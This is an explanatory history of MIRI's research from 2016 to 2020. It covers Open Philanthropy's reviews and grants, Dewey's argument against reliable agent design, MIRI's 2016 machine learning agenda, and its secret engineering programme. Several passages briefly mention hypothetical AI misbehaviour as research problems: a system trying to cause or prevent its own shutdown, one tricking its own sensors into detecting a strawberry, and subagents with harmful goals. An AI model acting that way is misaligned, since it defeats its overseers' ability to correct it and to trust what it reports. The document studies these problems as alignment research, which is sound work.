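Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. All five concerned reliable agent design:

- Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had extended a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that it could reason about proofs in its own logic.
- Vanessa Kosoy had drafted a theory of "optimal predictors", which treats approximate calculation as a form of Bayesian estimation.
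- "Inductive coherence" was a way to give probabilities to unproved mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them.
- "Asymptotic convergence" was a method for learning statistical patterns when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays.
- Logical induction was still unpublished, and MIRI presented it in person.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next person hired would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that one of its advisors might have helped to write. The five papers were therefore not simply MIRI's best work. Soares had proposed a paper on reflective oracles that he thought would impress reviewers more than most of the others, but it was not included.

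Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Logical induction, MIRI's strongest theorem, got the least outside scrutiny. MIRI had asked for confidentiality until it had written up the result, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda would make AI safer. The advisors and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

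### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisors thought a version of MIRI's approach could be valuable if someone pursued it well.

The advisors agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They could hold this view in 2016 without expecting AI to arrive that soon. MIRI's leaders gave a related reason when they let the team go in 2024. Because the advisors' objection concerned both timing and deep learning, it supports two of the explanations for MIRI's retreat, that there might be too little time for theory and that theory might not fit the systems people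 were building.

The reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose software could support a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth, provided one assumes that enough very large infinite sets exist. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. The reviewer mainly complained that nobody had yet tried the method on real self-updating software.

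Even this paper did not persuade the advisors that the problem mattered. One said it seemed to be the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This advisor expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. The other thought the work was about as promising as other proposals in the field. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that rules of thumb approximate some ideal, and that if the ideal would fail, the approximation probably won't work well either. That is a fair reason to study ideal reasoners, but it doesn't show that logical proof is the ideal that practical systems approximate. Soares agreed with the reviewers that nobody was likely to prove strong claims about real AI systems.

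The asymptotic convergence paper received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly. This reviewer also found gaps in the proofs. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

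An outside reviewer of "Inductive coherence" pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and that a user probably has no way to tell how close today's probability is to the final one. An advisor objected more fundamentally that MIRI had described reasoning that eventually becomes very good, which is different from safe reasoning. A system can miss some pattern and still be quite safe if it is appropriately uncertain. But meeting MIRI's condition would still allow a system to be certain of something false, as long as more computing time would correct it. Logical induction is better calibrated, but its guarantees also hold only eventually.

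The same advisor gave the work on double Q-learning as an example of better research. In Q-learning, a program learns from trial and error how good each situation is. Researchers found that it systematically overestimates this, corrected the bias with double Q-learning, and saw better performance in deep neural networks. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but he expected the existing machine learning community to do it anyway. He thought basic research like MIRI's could instead change which kind of AI people built first. The advisors doubted both that MIRI could bring about such a change and that the change was necessary.

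Open Philanthropy summed up the advisors' discussion by saying that the output it had reviewed was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. Later readers often repeated this comparison. The comparison covered only the reviewed work, not everything MIRI had produced. The advisors stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. An advisor later denied that anyone had reached the one-to-three-year estimate by counting papers.

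### A poor review that MIRI had predicted

MIRI told Open Philanthropy in advance that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, and that this would be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares gave probabilities for the outside reviewers' reactions to each written paper:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
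| Asymptotic convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% |

He was roughly right about the overall reception. But he had given Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which did best, only a 10% chance of a good review, and had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

If MIRI was right about how reviewers behave, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, an unenthusiastic review changes the odds that MIRI had made substantial progress as follows:

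odds after = odds before × P(unimpressed | progress) / P(unimpressed | no progress)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI had made progress, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 95% of the time if it had not. Learning that the reviewers were unimpressed would lower the probability of progress only to about 46%. A single enthusiastic review would change it much more, raising it to 80%, because the chance of such a review is 20% if there had been progress and 5% if there had not.

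These numbers are only an illustration and rely on MIRI's own account of why outsiders were unimpressed, which Yudkowsky had defended before the review. Like Soares, he expected good ideas to look obvious afterwards, and he took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for an AI system indifferent to being switched off failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because it turned a vague worry into an open problem.

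Trivial ideas look obvious afterwards, and deep ones may well too, so Soares's standard gives a funder no quick way to tell them apart. He hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually let outsiders judge its intuitions.

The prediction also doesn't apply to much of the review. Whether a proof has a gap doesn't depend on the reader's sympathies. The advisors' doubts about relevance came from arguments about how future AI would reason, and Dewey's came after far more conversation with MIRI than any outside reviewer had. Open Philanthropy did note, in MIRI's favour, that Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Perhaps better understanding made him more hopeful, though people also tend to spend longer on subjects they already find promising.

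### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. It settled on $500,000 for one year, close to what it expected to offer stronger academic groups, with a good chance of renewal. It gave credit for MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and for the staff time the review had taken. It also wanted more people working on AI risk and more variety in their approaches, and it thought MIRI's research was harder than most to fund from other sources. A small grant would sustain a neglected line of research in case the reviewers were wrong.

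Open Philanthropy's reservations went beyond the five papers. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and almost no hands-on experience of machine learning, because it guessed that safety research works best when closely tied to the latest machine learning. This intuition favoured empirical research. According to MIRI (2016), the four advisors had just co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on safety problems in machine learning. One critic later complained that Open Philanthropy had consulted nobody with a comparable commitment to MIRI's style of theory. Another replied that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and that nobody outside MIRI knew it better.

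MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. But it noted that the two papers reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction, and it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been steps in the right direction. The work that followed supports MIRI's view. The two papers gave separate methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns, and the difficulty of combining them led to logical induction, which does both.

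### Dewey's argument against reliable agent design

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of reliable agent design. He expected that parts of it would turn out to be mistaken. MIRI's researchers had often failed to give him crisp reasons for their priorities, so he set out the most convincing version of their case that he and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, could construct:

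1. Advanced AI will have huge effects, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Builders who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So builders without such a description will probably cause a catastrophe, and should start by working one out.

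Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry if nobody could describe what an advanced system was doing.

Soares thought the summary was decent but revised its premise about minor mistakes. He expected AI software to have bugs, but he worried about early design choices that look small and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He also thought a serious flaw would most likely leave a system that didn't work, or a visibly misaligned one that its builders could not repair in any reasonable time.

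His version is easier to believe than the original, but it also strengthens Dewey's argument. If most failures appear before a system is released, builders can learn from some of them. Soares's case then depends on how long repairs take and how much time builders have.

Dewey attached rough probabilities to his own view:

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| Reliable agent design will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
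| If it matured and people did little other alignment research, it would significantly help builders | about 20% |
| It would significantly help, given the other research that people are likely to do | about 10% |
| Learning to reason from humans is more promising | about 75% |

He did not get these figures by multiplying one by another. The fall from 20% to 10% means he expected other research to make reliable agent design unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would help by itself. He treated the 10% figure as the one that should guide funding decisions.

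His main technical reason for doubt was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for good reasoning to find, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. The closest existing examples were Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, Hutter's extension of it to agents, and nobody seemed to have applied them to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. Any practical version might also need approximations that lost the properties that made the theory attractive. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite unlike the systems of 2017.

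Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Engineers use probability theory to understand and justify their methods even when they can't follow it exactly, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. His examples show that basic theory can guide engineering, but not that the theories MIRI was developing would do so, and they leave out elegant theories that never found a use.

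Dewey used the name "learning to reason from humans" for a family of approaches based largely on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Christiano argued that the system would not need a perfect understanding of what people want, since even a vague one is enough for it to know that they don't want it to kill them. If it also asks for guidance and does not manipulate anyone, people can correct its remaining errors. Dewey hoped that such a system would also become more cautious in unfamiliar situations. He went no higher than 75% because learned rules might be hard to trust in a system much more powerful than a person, and because parts of MIRI's research, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary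 after all.

One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that it was also more concrete, and so easier to criticise. He added that MIRI would face many of the same difficulties, since an ideal reasoner that learns from evidence has reliability problems much like those of a neural network. He put the chance that his overall approach could work at about 50%, and thought MIRI's answer to whether it could work was "obviously not". That gap probably explains more of the dispute than any particular theorem. Someone who thinks the easier approaches will fail has reason to work on reliable agent design even if it has only a 10% chance of success.

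### Four reasons for the same research

Part of the difficulty was that people defended reliable agent design for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, separated four of them:

| Argument | What the research would have to provide | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that helps with AI safety | Other research may help more |
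| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Imprecise ideas may be too far removed from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory may not help in practice |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however it was built | As for precise specification |

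The last two, precise specification and prediction, are easy to confuse. Precise specification requires that we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how some advanced system of its builders' choosing will act, while prediction requires this for all advanced systems, including opaque neural networks that somebody else has trained. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although John Wentworth, who worked elsewhere in the field, said it was his goal.

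When Dewey complained about the missing precedents, he was mostly criticizing precise specification. Rice and Manheim read him as arguing that even an exact theory would not help align real systems, and they thought he might also have attributed the prediction goal to MIRI. Soares was mostly defending deconfusion. He said MIRI chose problems because it expected their solutions to help with many kinds of failure, not because each problem matched a particular failure. So even if Dewey is right that nobody would build an AI system from MIRI's axioms, that would not refute the reason Soares gave for the work.

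But two AI safety researchers raised objections to MIRI's case for deconfusion. Rohin Shah argued that only a precise theory stays reliable across several steps of reasoning, and MIRI's ideas about agency in general had to be applied to machine learning and then to advanced AI. Richard Ngo pointed out that safety work on machine learning also makes people less confused. These objections weaken MIRI's claim that agent foundations deserved priority, which a funder choosing between projects has to assess, but they don't show that the research was useless.

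### Advocates and field-building

Some of Dewey's reasons concerned how other researchers received the work. He thought a very promising line of research would have won more strong advocates among AI researchers, and he took the shortage of them as evidence against it. He doubted that MIRI's unusual style and distance from academia explained the lack of interest, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's. Researchers had also taken up other topics from MIRI. Stuart Russell made value alignment a central theme of his work, and people at his research centre in Berkeley published on value specification and corrigibility. This is good evidence that researchers did not reject ideas simply because they came from MIRI. It is weaker evidence about the merits of reliable agent design, since the other topics were easier to connect with existing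 work on machine learning.

Dewey himself gave a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, based mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously, and on the lack of good objections. Few professional philosophers had become advocates, but in this case he blamed social dynamics and poor communication, and still thought the work was good.

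The two judgements are consistent only because he had expert supporters for the decision theory and had found no comparable ones for reliable agent design. A few such supporters could therefore change his conclusion about agent design, even if the wider field remained indifferent.

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety to come from field-building, which meant increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Reliable agent design attracted few AI researchers, so it did little for that goal. This would be a reason against funding it even if MIRI's mathematics were correct and important. A lack of support can also sustain itself, because research with few supporters gets less money to spread its ideas and then finds fewer supporters.

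Dewey saw part of this problem. He thought somebody should fund enough of the work for AI researchers to encounter it and for its value to become clear if he was wrong. Other funders were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money would make more difference there. But he thought MIRI's existing size was about right for the purpose, and he was ambivalent about paying for expansion. His field-building argument clearly supports the competition explanation, one of the four for MIRI's retreat, because it shows that a funder preferred other research partly for drawing more recruits.

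### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the earlier rate and not far below the $1.5 million it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy explained that a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated outstanding by at least one of the foundation's close advisors. In 2016 the foundation had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

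This was the kind of supporter that Dewey's argument had lacked. The decision also fits the earlier calculation, in which one enthusiastic expert outweighs several unimpressed ones. But the foundation's advisors, taken together, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, and it had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It would not normally have made such a grant because of one review, but it also gave weight to what it already liked about MIRI. It had funded more AI safety groups by then, too, so a large grant would no longer look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

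The timing counts against the idea that the funder pushed MIRI away from theory. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably want a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit before renewing its support in the longer term. A year later it increased that support because of a theorem. This was the most valuable outside endorsement agent foundations had received, but MIRI had already begun to move its main effort to the new engineering programme, and agent foundations lost its priority that year.

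### Whether MIRI was short of money

The later grants were larger still:

| Year | Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a scheme to help programmers retrain for work on AI risk. This brings the grants to about $14.76 million, in line with the EA Forum's total.

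Before 2019, a single programme officer recommended the size of the foundation's grants to MIRI. That year, according to MIRI (2019), a small committee of staff and outside advisors began setting grants to several large organisations in the effective altruism community by averaging its members' judgements. The 2019 grant was originally $2,112,500, and a later addition brought it to the figure in the table. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of the money, repeated this in 2020. The bigger grants therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy had come to share MIRI's view of the research.

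MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the new grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. An update from MIRI (2020) says Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with that partnership.

Even in 2016, MIRI had about $2.5 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, so it was not in financial trouble. The smaller grant limited how fast it could grow, though, and came while agent foundations was still its main work, so the 2016 review probably left the programme with fewer researchers than a larger grant would have. MIRI still planned to double its research team with help from other donors.

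Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. By 2020 Open Philanthropy alone was giving MIRI $4.38 million a year. The large grants were for general support, so MIRI's leaders could have used more of the money to expand agent foundations. From 2017, however, they put the engineering programme first.

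## The secret engineering programme of 2017 to 2020 and why it was given up

Before the engineering programme, MIRI had also tried to move closer to mainstream AI research by launching a machine learning agenda in 2016, but the researchers behind it moved on to other things during 2017.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

MIRI (2016) announced in May that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of their time on the new agenda for at least a year. They wanted to know how to make AGI safe if it came from techniques like those already in use. They concentrated on systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction, leaving aside systems that try to improve the whole world over the long term, and they chose eight problems to start with:

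| Problem | What a solution would let a system do |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | Ask for help with a picture of a tank in sunshine, if every tank in its training examples stood under cloud |
| Informed oversight | Report whether its short story copies another one, so that a person can judge the story fairly |
| Human imitation | Imitate a person fully, and not only in the respects that an automatic checker can detect |
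| Conservative concepts | Make burritos like the 100 it has seen, and avoid tiny ones that only just count as burritos |
| Environmental goals | Put a strawberry in the room instead of tricking its own sensors into detecting one |
| Low impact | Build a house for a homeless family without tearing down nearby houses for materials |
| Mild optimization | Stop when it has done the job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Pursue its task without trying to cause or prevent its own shutdown |

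Taylor's group wanted a general way to measure and limit a system's impact, because programmers could forbid the house-building system to touch nearby houses but couldn't foresee every harmful side effect. Solving any one of several research problems might prevent the same accident. Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask its owner whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts would assume that they aren't. MIRI hoped that a system with several such protections would be safer than one with a single protection, and that some would still work if others turned out to be impossible.

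In its July announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI placed the agenda between two others. Its agent foundations researchers started with the least understood problems, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" started with those easiest to connect with existing systems. Taylor's group shared several topics with "Concrete Problems" but had more advanced systems in mind. Most of the planned work was still theory about machine learning rather than experiments. MIRI nevertheless expected the agenda to make collaboration with machine learning researchers easier than its work on logical uncertainty had.

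MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that its priorities had shifted somewhat. Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined. MIRI gave a further reason in *2017 in review* (2018), saying that it still thought the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It's hard to tell how much each reason mattered. An agenda with three main researchers is hard to continue after two leave, but they may have left partly because progress was slow. By spring 2017 Taylor was already working with Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on a different question, which MIRI described as how Solomonoff-style prediction could give rise to subagents with harmful goals.

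Shorter timelines can't by themselves explain why MIRI dropped Taylor's agenda. A reply in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case* described the agenda as research for a pessimistic scenario in which there is little time before AGI and AI systems are not much more principled than deep learning. In 2017 MIRI decided that short timelines were more likely than it had thought, and that AGI was therefore more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time. By that reasoning, the agenda should have become more important, but MIRI put its main effort into replacing the techniques Taylor's group had started from.

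### New foundations for optimization

MIRI (2017) explained in its December fundraiser that it wanted a replacement because it thought the builders of AGI would need to know what problem each part of the system was working on and how the parts fitted together, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no hidden weaknesses. For most approaches to AI, it did not expect builders to gain this understanding afterwards without a delay of several years. It therefore wanted to steer the field towards kinds of AI that would be easier to understand from the start.

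The new directions grew out of separate ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In 2018, Soares described only their general themes. The most ambitious was to find new low-level foundations for optimization. Gradient descent works on a very wide range of problems because it needs little more than a number to reduce and a way to calculate the slope. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as broadly but produce systems that people could understand and direct. It did not expect to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be recognising cats in pictures any time soon.

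MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without going back to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers wrote the symbols and rules by hand. Third, it tested in software certain alignment problems that were deeper than those researchers had previously put into a computer environment.

MIRI's programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language that suits mathematically minded people. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as a number, a list of numbers or a function that turns one into the other, and the computer rejects a program whose types don't fit together. In the richer forms of type theory, the mathematics behind such systems, a type can stand for a mathematical claim, and a program of that type is a proof of it. Soares told applicants that this would give them clear feedback, because they could tell definitively whether a program's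 types were accepted and whether they had a proof. Such checks can catch many mistakes, but a program can pass them all and still be useless for building a capable AI.

Outsiders could only guess whether the idea was sound. When Rob Bensinger (2018) of MIRI posted the update as *On MIRI's new research directions*, one of them, Charlie Steiner, objected in the comments that any system that recognises cats will be very complicated, whatever mathematical form it takes. Perhaps a designer could organise the complexity into reusable pieces that are small enough for a person to understand and have few connections between them. Ordinary neural networks don't provide this kind of organisation. It may or may not resemble what MIRI was attempting.

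Another commenter, John Maxwell, complained that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. In mathematics it means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, which is the purpose of gradient descent. MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Soares used both senses in his update. He wanted an alternative to gradient descent, and he also wanted to know how to limit the optimization inside an optimizer. The connection between the two was arguably the whole point, because MIRI feared that the mathematical kind would accidentally produce the other. But the public description doesn't explain how the new foundations would prevent this.

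### Money and engineers

The ideas behind the programme predated MIRI's new timelines. Fallenstein had begun an early version around 2015, and at least one of the other directions drew heavily on alternatives that Soares was considering that year. In 2017, MIRI felt more urgency and had much more money. It raised about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. Cryptocurrency donations made up about 42% of this, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy's payment for the year was only about a fifth of the total. MIRI was therefore unusually free to choose its direction, so a funder probably did not force the change.

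MIRI also expected the new work to make better use of money. Soares said that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, whose taste in problems had to match its own closely. The new research seemed to "give out its own guideposts", meaning that one result suggested what to try next, so MIRI could hire good engineers from many backgrounds.

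MIRI planned to add around ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. The first hires were Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at a search start-up. In November 2018 MIRI announced that Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer, had joined. Buck Shlegeris, who did most of the technical interviews for engineers, also worked on the secret research. He described this work in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing it.

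In 2017 MIRI particularly wanted engineers with machine learning experience. A year later Soares told applicants they needed neither a machine learning background nor a PhD, which makes sense for a programme that was trying to do without existing machine learning. MIRI (2019) reported that its research team had doubled in two years. MIRI's yearly spending, just under $2.1 million in 2017, more than tripled by 2020, though some of the later money paid for moving staff during the COVID-19 pandemic.

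### Experiments in the service of deconfusion

The programme looked more like empirical research than any of MIRI's earlier work did. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions and wanted to repeat the process quickly. MIRI warned donors that "experiment" means most attempts don't work.

But MIRI still judged its experiments by whether they helped researchers think more clearly about alignment, which it called deconfusion. An experiment could succeed even if the software did nothing impressive. Soares was not looking for measured improvements in existing systems, like the double Q-learning result that one of Open Philanthropy's advisors had praised. He thought that even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on the same principles too opaque to align.

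Soares described the new directions as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations. He wanted to recruit people who already cared about the same confusions and wanted to work on them by writing code. The 2017 programme therefore combined some of the tools of empirical alignment research with the goals of conceptual research. It is weak evidence that MIRI was adopting the empirical researchers' standards. If anything, MIRI hired engineers to pursue its old aims faster.

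### Why MIRI kept the research secret

In spring 2017 MIRI planned to review in the autumn whether to make any of its private projects public. By November 2018 it had instead extended secrecy to most of its research. Under this policy, which Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI kept results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

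MIRI kept the work secret partly because ideas about alignment might help people build more capable AI. Soares explained this with two examples. A computer normally gives the square root of 2 as a single rounded number. With interval arithmetic, it gives two numbers, such as 1.414 and 1.415, and guarantees that the true answer is between them. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't speed up any calculation, so its inventor could safely publish it. By contrast, probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody can classify pictures with it alone. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might turn out like either example, and that MIRI might need a very long time to find out which.

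He acknowledged that this danger would matter less if AGI was near, because people would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into new capabilities. So the shorter timelines that made MIRI hurry also weakened one of its main reasons for secrecy. Soares answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

A more personal reason was self-censorship. Soares and others noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported that they thought more freely and explored a wider range of ideas. David Manheim, another commenter on Bensinger's post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some threats publicly in case it gives somebody ideas. He thought that separating what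 one thinks about from what one can discuss had a real drawback.

Soares also thought that explaining unfinished ideas took time away from having better ones. Few outsiders wanted those ideas. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, and people who read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them. He compared MIRI to start-ups that work in "stealth mode" to avoid distraction, though he considered the improved focus a minor benefit.

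These reasons don't all call for the same amount of secrecy. MIRI could have saved time on writing by releasing rough notes with no explanation. To let people brainstorm freely, it only had to promise that nothing would be released without a later review, not that most of it would stay private. Only the fear of speeding up AI is a reason to withhold finished work for many years, and it applies to some ideas much more than others. Soares answered that nobody could reliably sort the ideas in advance, so MIRI would decide later what to share and with whom.

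### What secrecy cost

Soares expected the secrecy policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. MIRI would also do less to help researchers elsewhere, and keeping secrets would be socially and practically awkward. He planned to offset some of the harm to recruiting and worried little about the lost help to others. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full, but still thought the policy would speed up its research considerably. These drawbacks had stopped MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It became feasible partly because the donations of 2017 had helped to make money less scarce.

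The policy did less visible damage to fundraising and recruiting than Soares had feared. MIRI doubled its research team without publishing the work, and in 2020 it received about $6.4 million from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors. Nobody knows who else would have applied or donated if the work had been public.

The harm to other researchers was harder to see from inside MIRI. Ben Pace, commenting in 2018, found the policy sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress, but called it a very bad strategy for building up the field. Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might work at MIRI five years later were already preparing by reading its research. A commenter planning a dissertation on topics such as low impact and mild optimization thought the secrecy might well be beneficial, but dreaded spending years duplicating something MIRI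 already knew. The worry was reasonable, because these topics came from MIRI's own abandoned machine learning agenda. Another writer later complained, in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, that for some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or what had failed.

MIRI's researchers also kept secrets from each other. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor wrote that many researchers had secret projects in 2017 and that she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were instead to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Soares's list of drawbacks included the loss of criticism from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.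 Under the rule Taylor described, people at MIRI also lost some of the criticism they could have given each other.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood him in some conversations. The example he discussed concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not dispute the rule about asking colleagues. Taylor argued that the rule protected very little, since a researcher could have admitted to having a secret project without saying what it was. Another participant thought many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than working out exactly what they could share. Taylor answered that the policy was compulsory. They could both be right, because people may welcome a compulsory rule that saves them trouble. Taylor left MIRI in 2017, before it announced the general policy, so her account can't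 show how long the rule lasted.

Abram Demski saw much more of the secrecy, having worked on agent foundations at MIRI from 2017 until it let the team go in 2024. Shortly afterwards, he wrote that he thought secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets, though he knew some people at MIRI disagreed. The experience had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. People at MIRI had always assumed that a good enough result would lead to something, but he never understood what. He still believed that researchers should do some work in private, especially on dangerous capabilities.

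Demski and Soares disagreed about whether secrecy made research faster. Neither had a good comparison, because MIRI did not run the same project both in public and in secret. Soares relied on what researchers reported about closed retreats, and Demski on an impression formed over seven years, mostly of a different line of research. But they may have been noticing different effects. People working in secret probably have more ideas but take longer to discover which ones are bad. If so, secrecy would help most at the beginning of a project and do more harm the longer it went on.

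The policy also affected who could judge MIRI's work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's reviewers found gaps in proofs even though they did not share MIRI's priorities, but outsiders could not check the new programme in this way. The policy freed researchers from standards that MIRI thought unsuitable for early ideas, such as better performance on a familiar task, and Soares encouraged them not to worry about persuading a wide audience. It also removed checks that don't depend on taste. If the work had been published, a programmer elsewhere could have run the code to see whether it optimized anything, and a mathematician could have looked for mistakes in the theory. Outsiders already found it hard to see deconfusion in a published paper. With nothing published, they had only the word of MIRI's leaders that the research was going well, and later that it was not.

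### The December 2020 statement

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. By December 2020 the project had, in Soares's words, "largely failed".

MIRI partly credited this decision to its new living arrangements. It moved most of its operations out of Berkeley when the pandemic began, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in quieter places. MIRI reported that they got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle important questions, and changed direction more often. It called the move away from the 2017 programme the biggest of these changes. This suggests that feedback had been too slow before. Secrecy did not change, so working at the office may have slowed feedback more than secrecy did.

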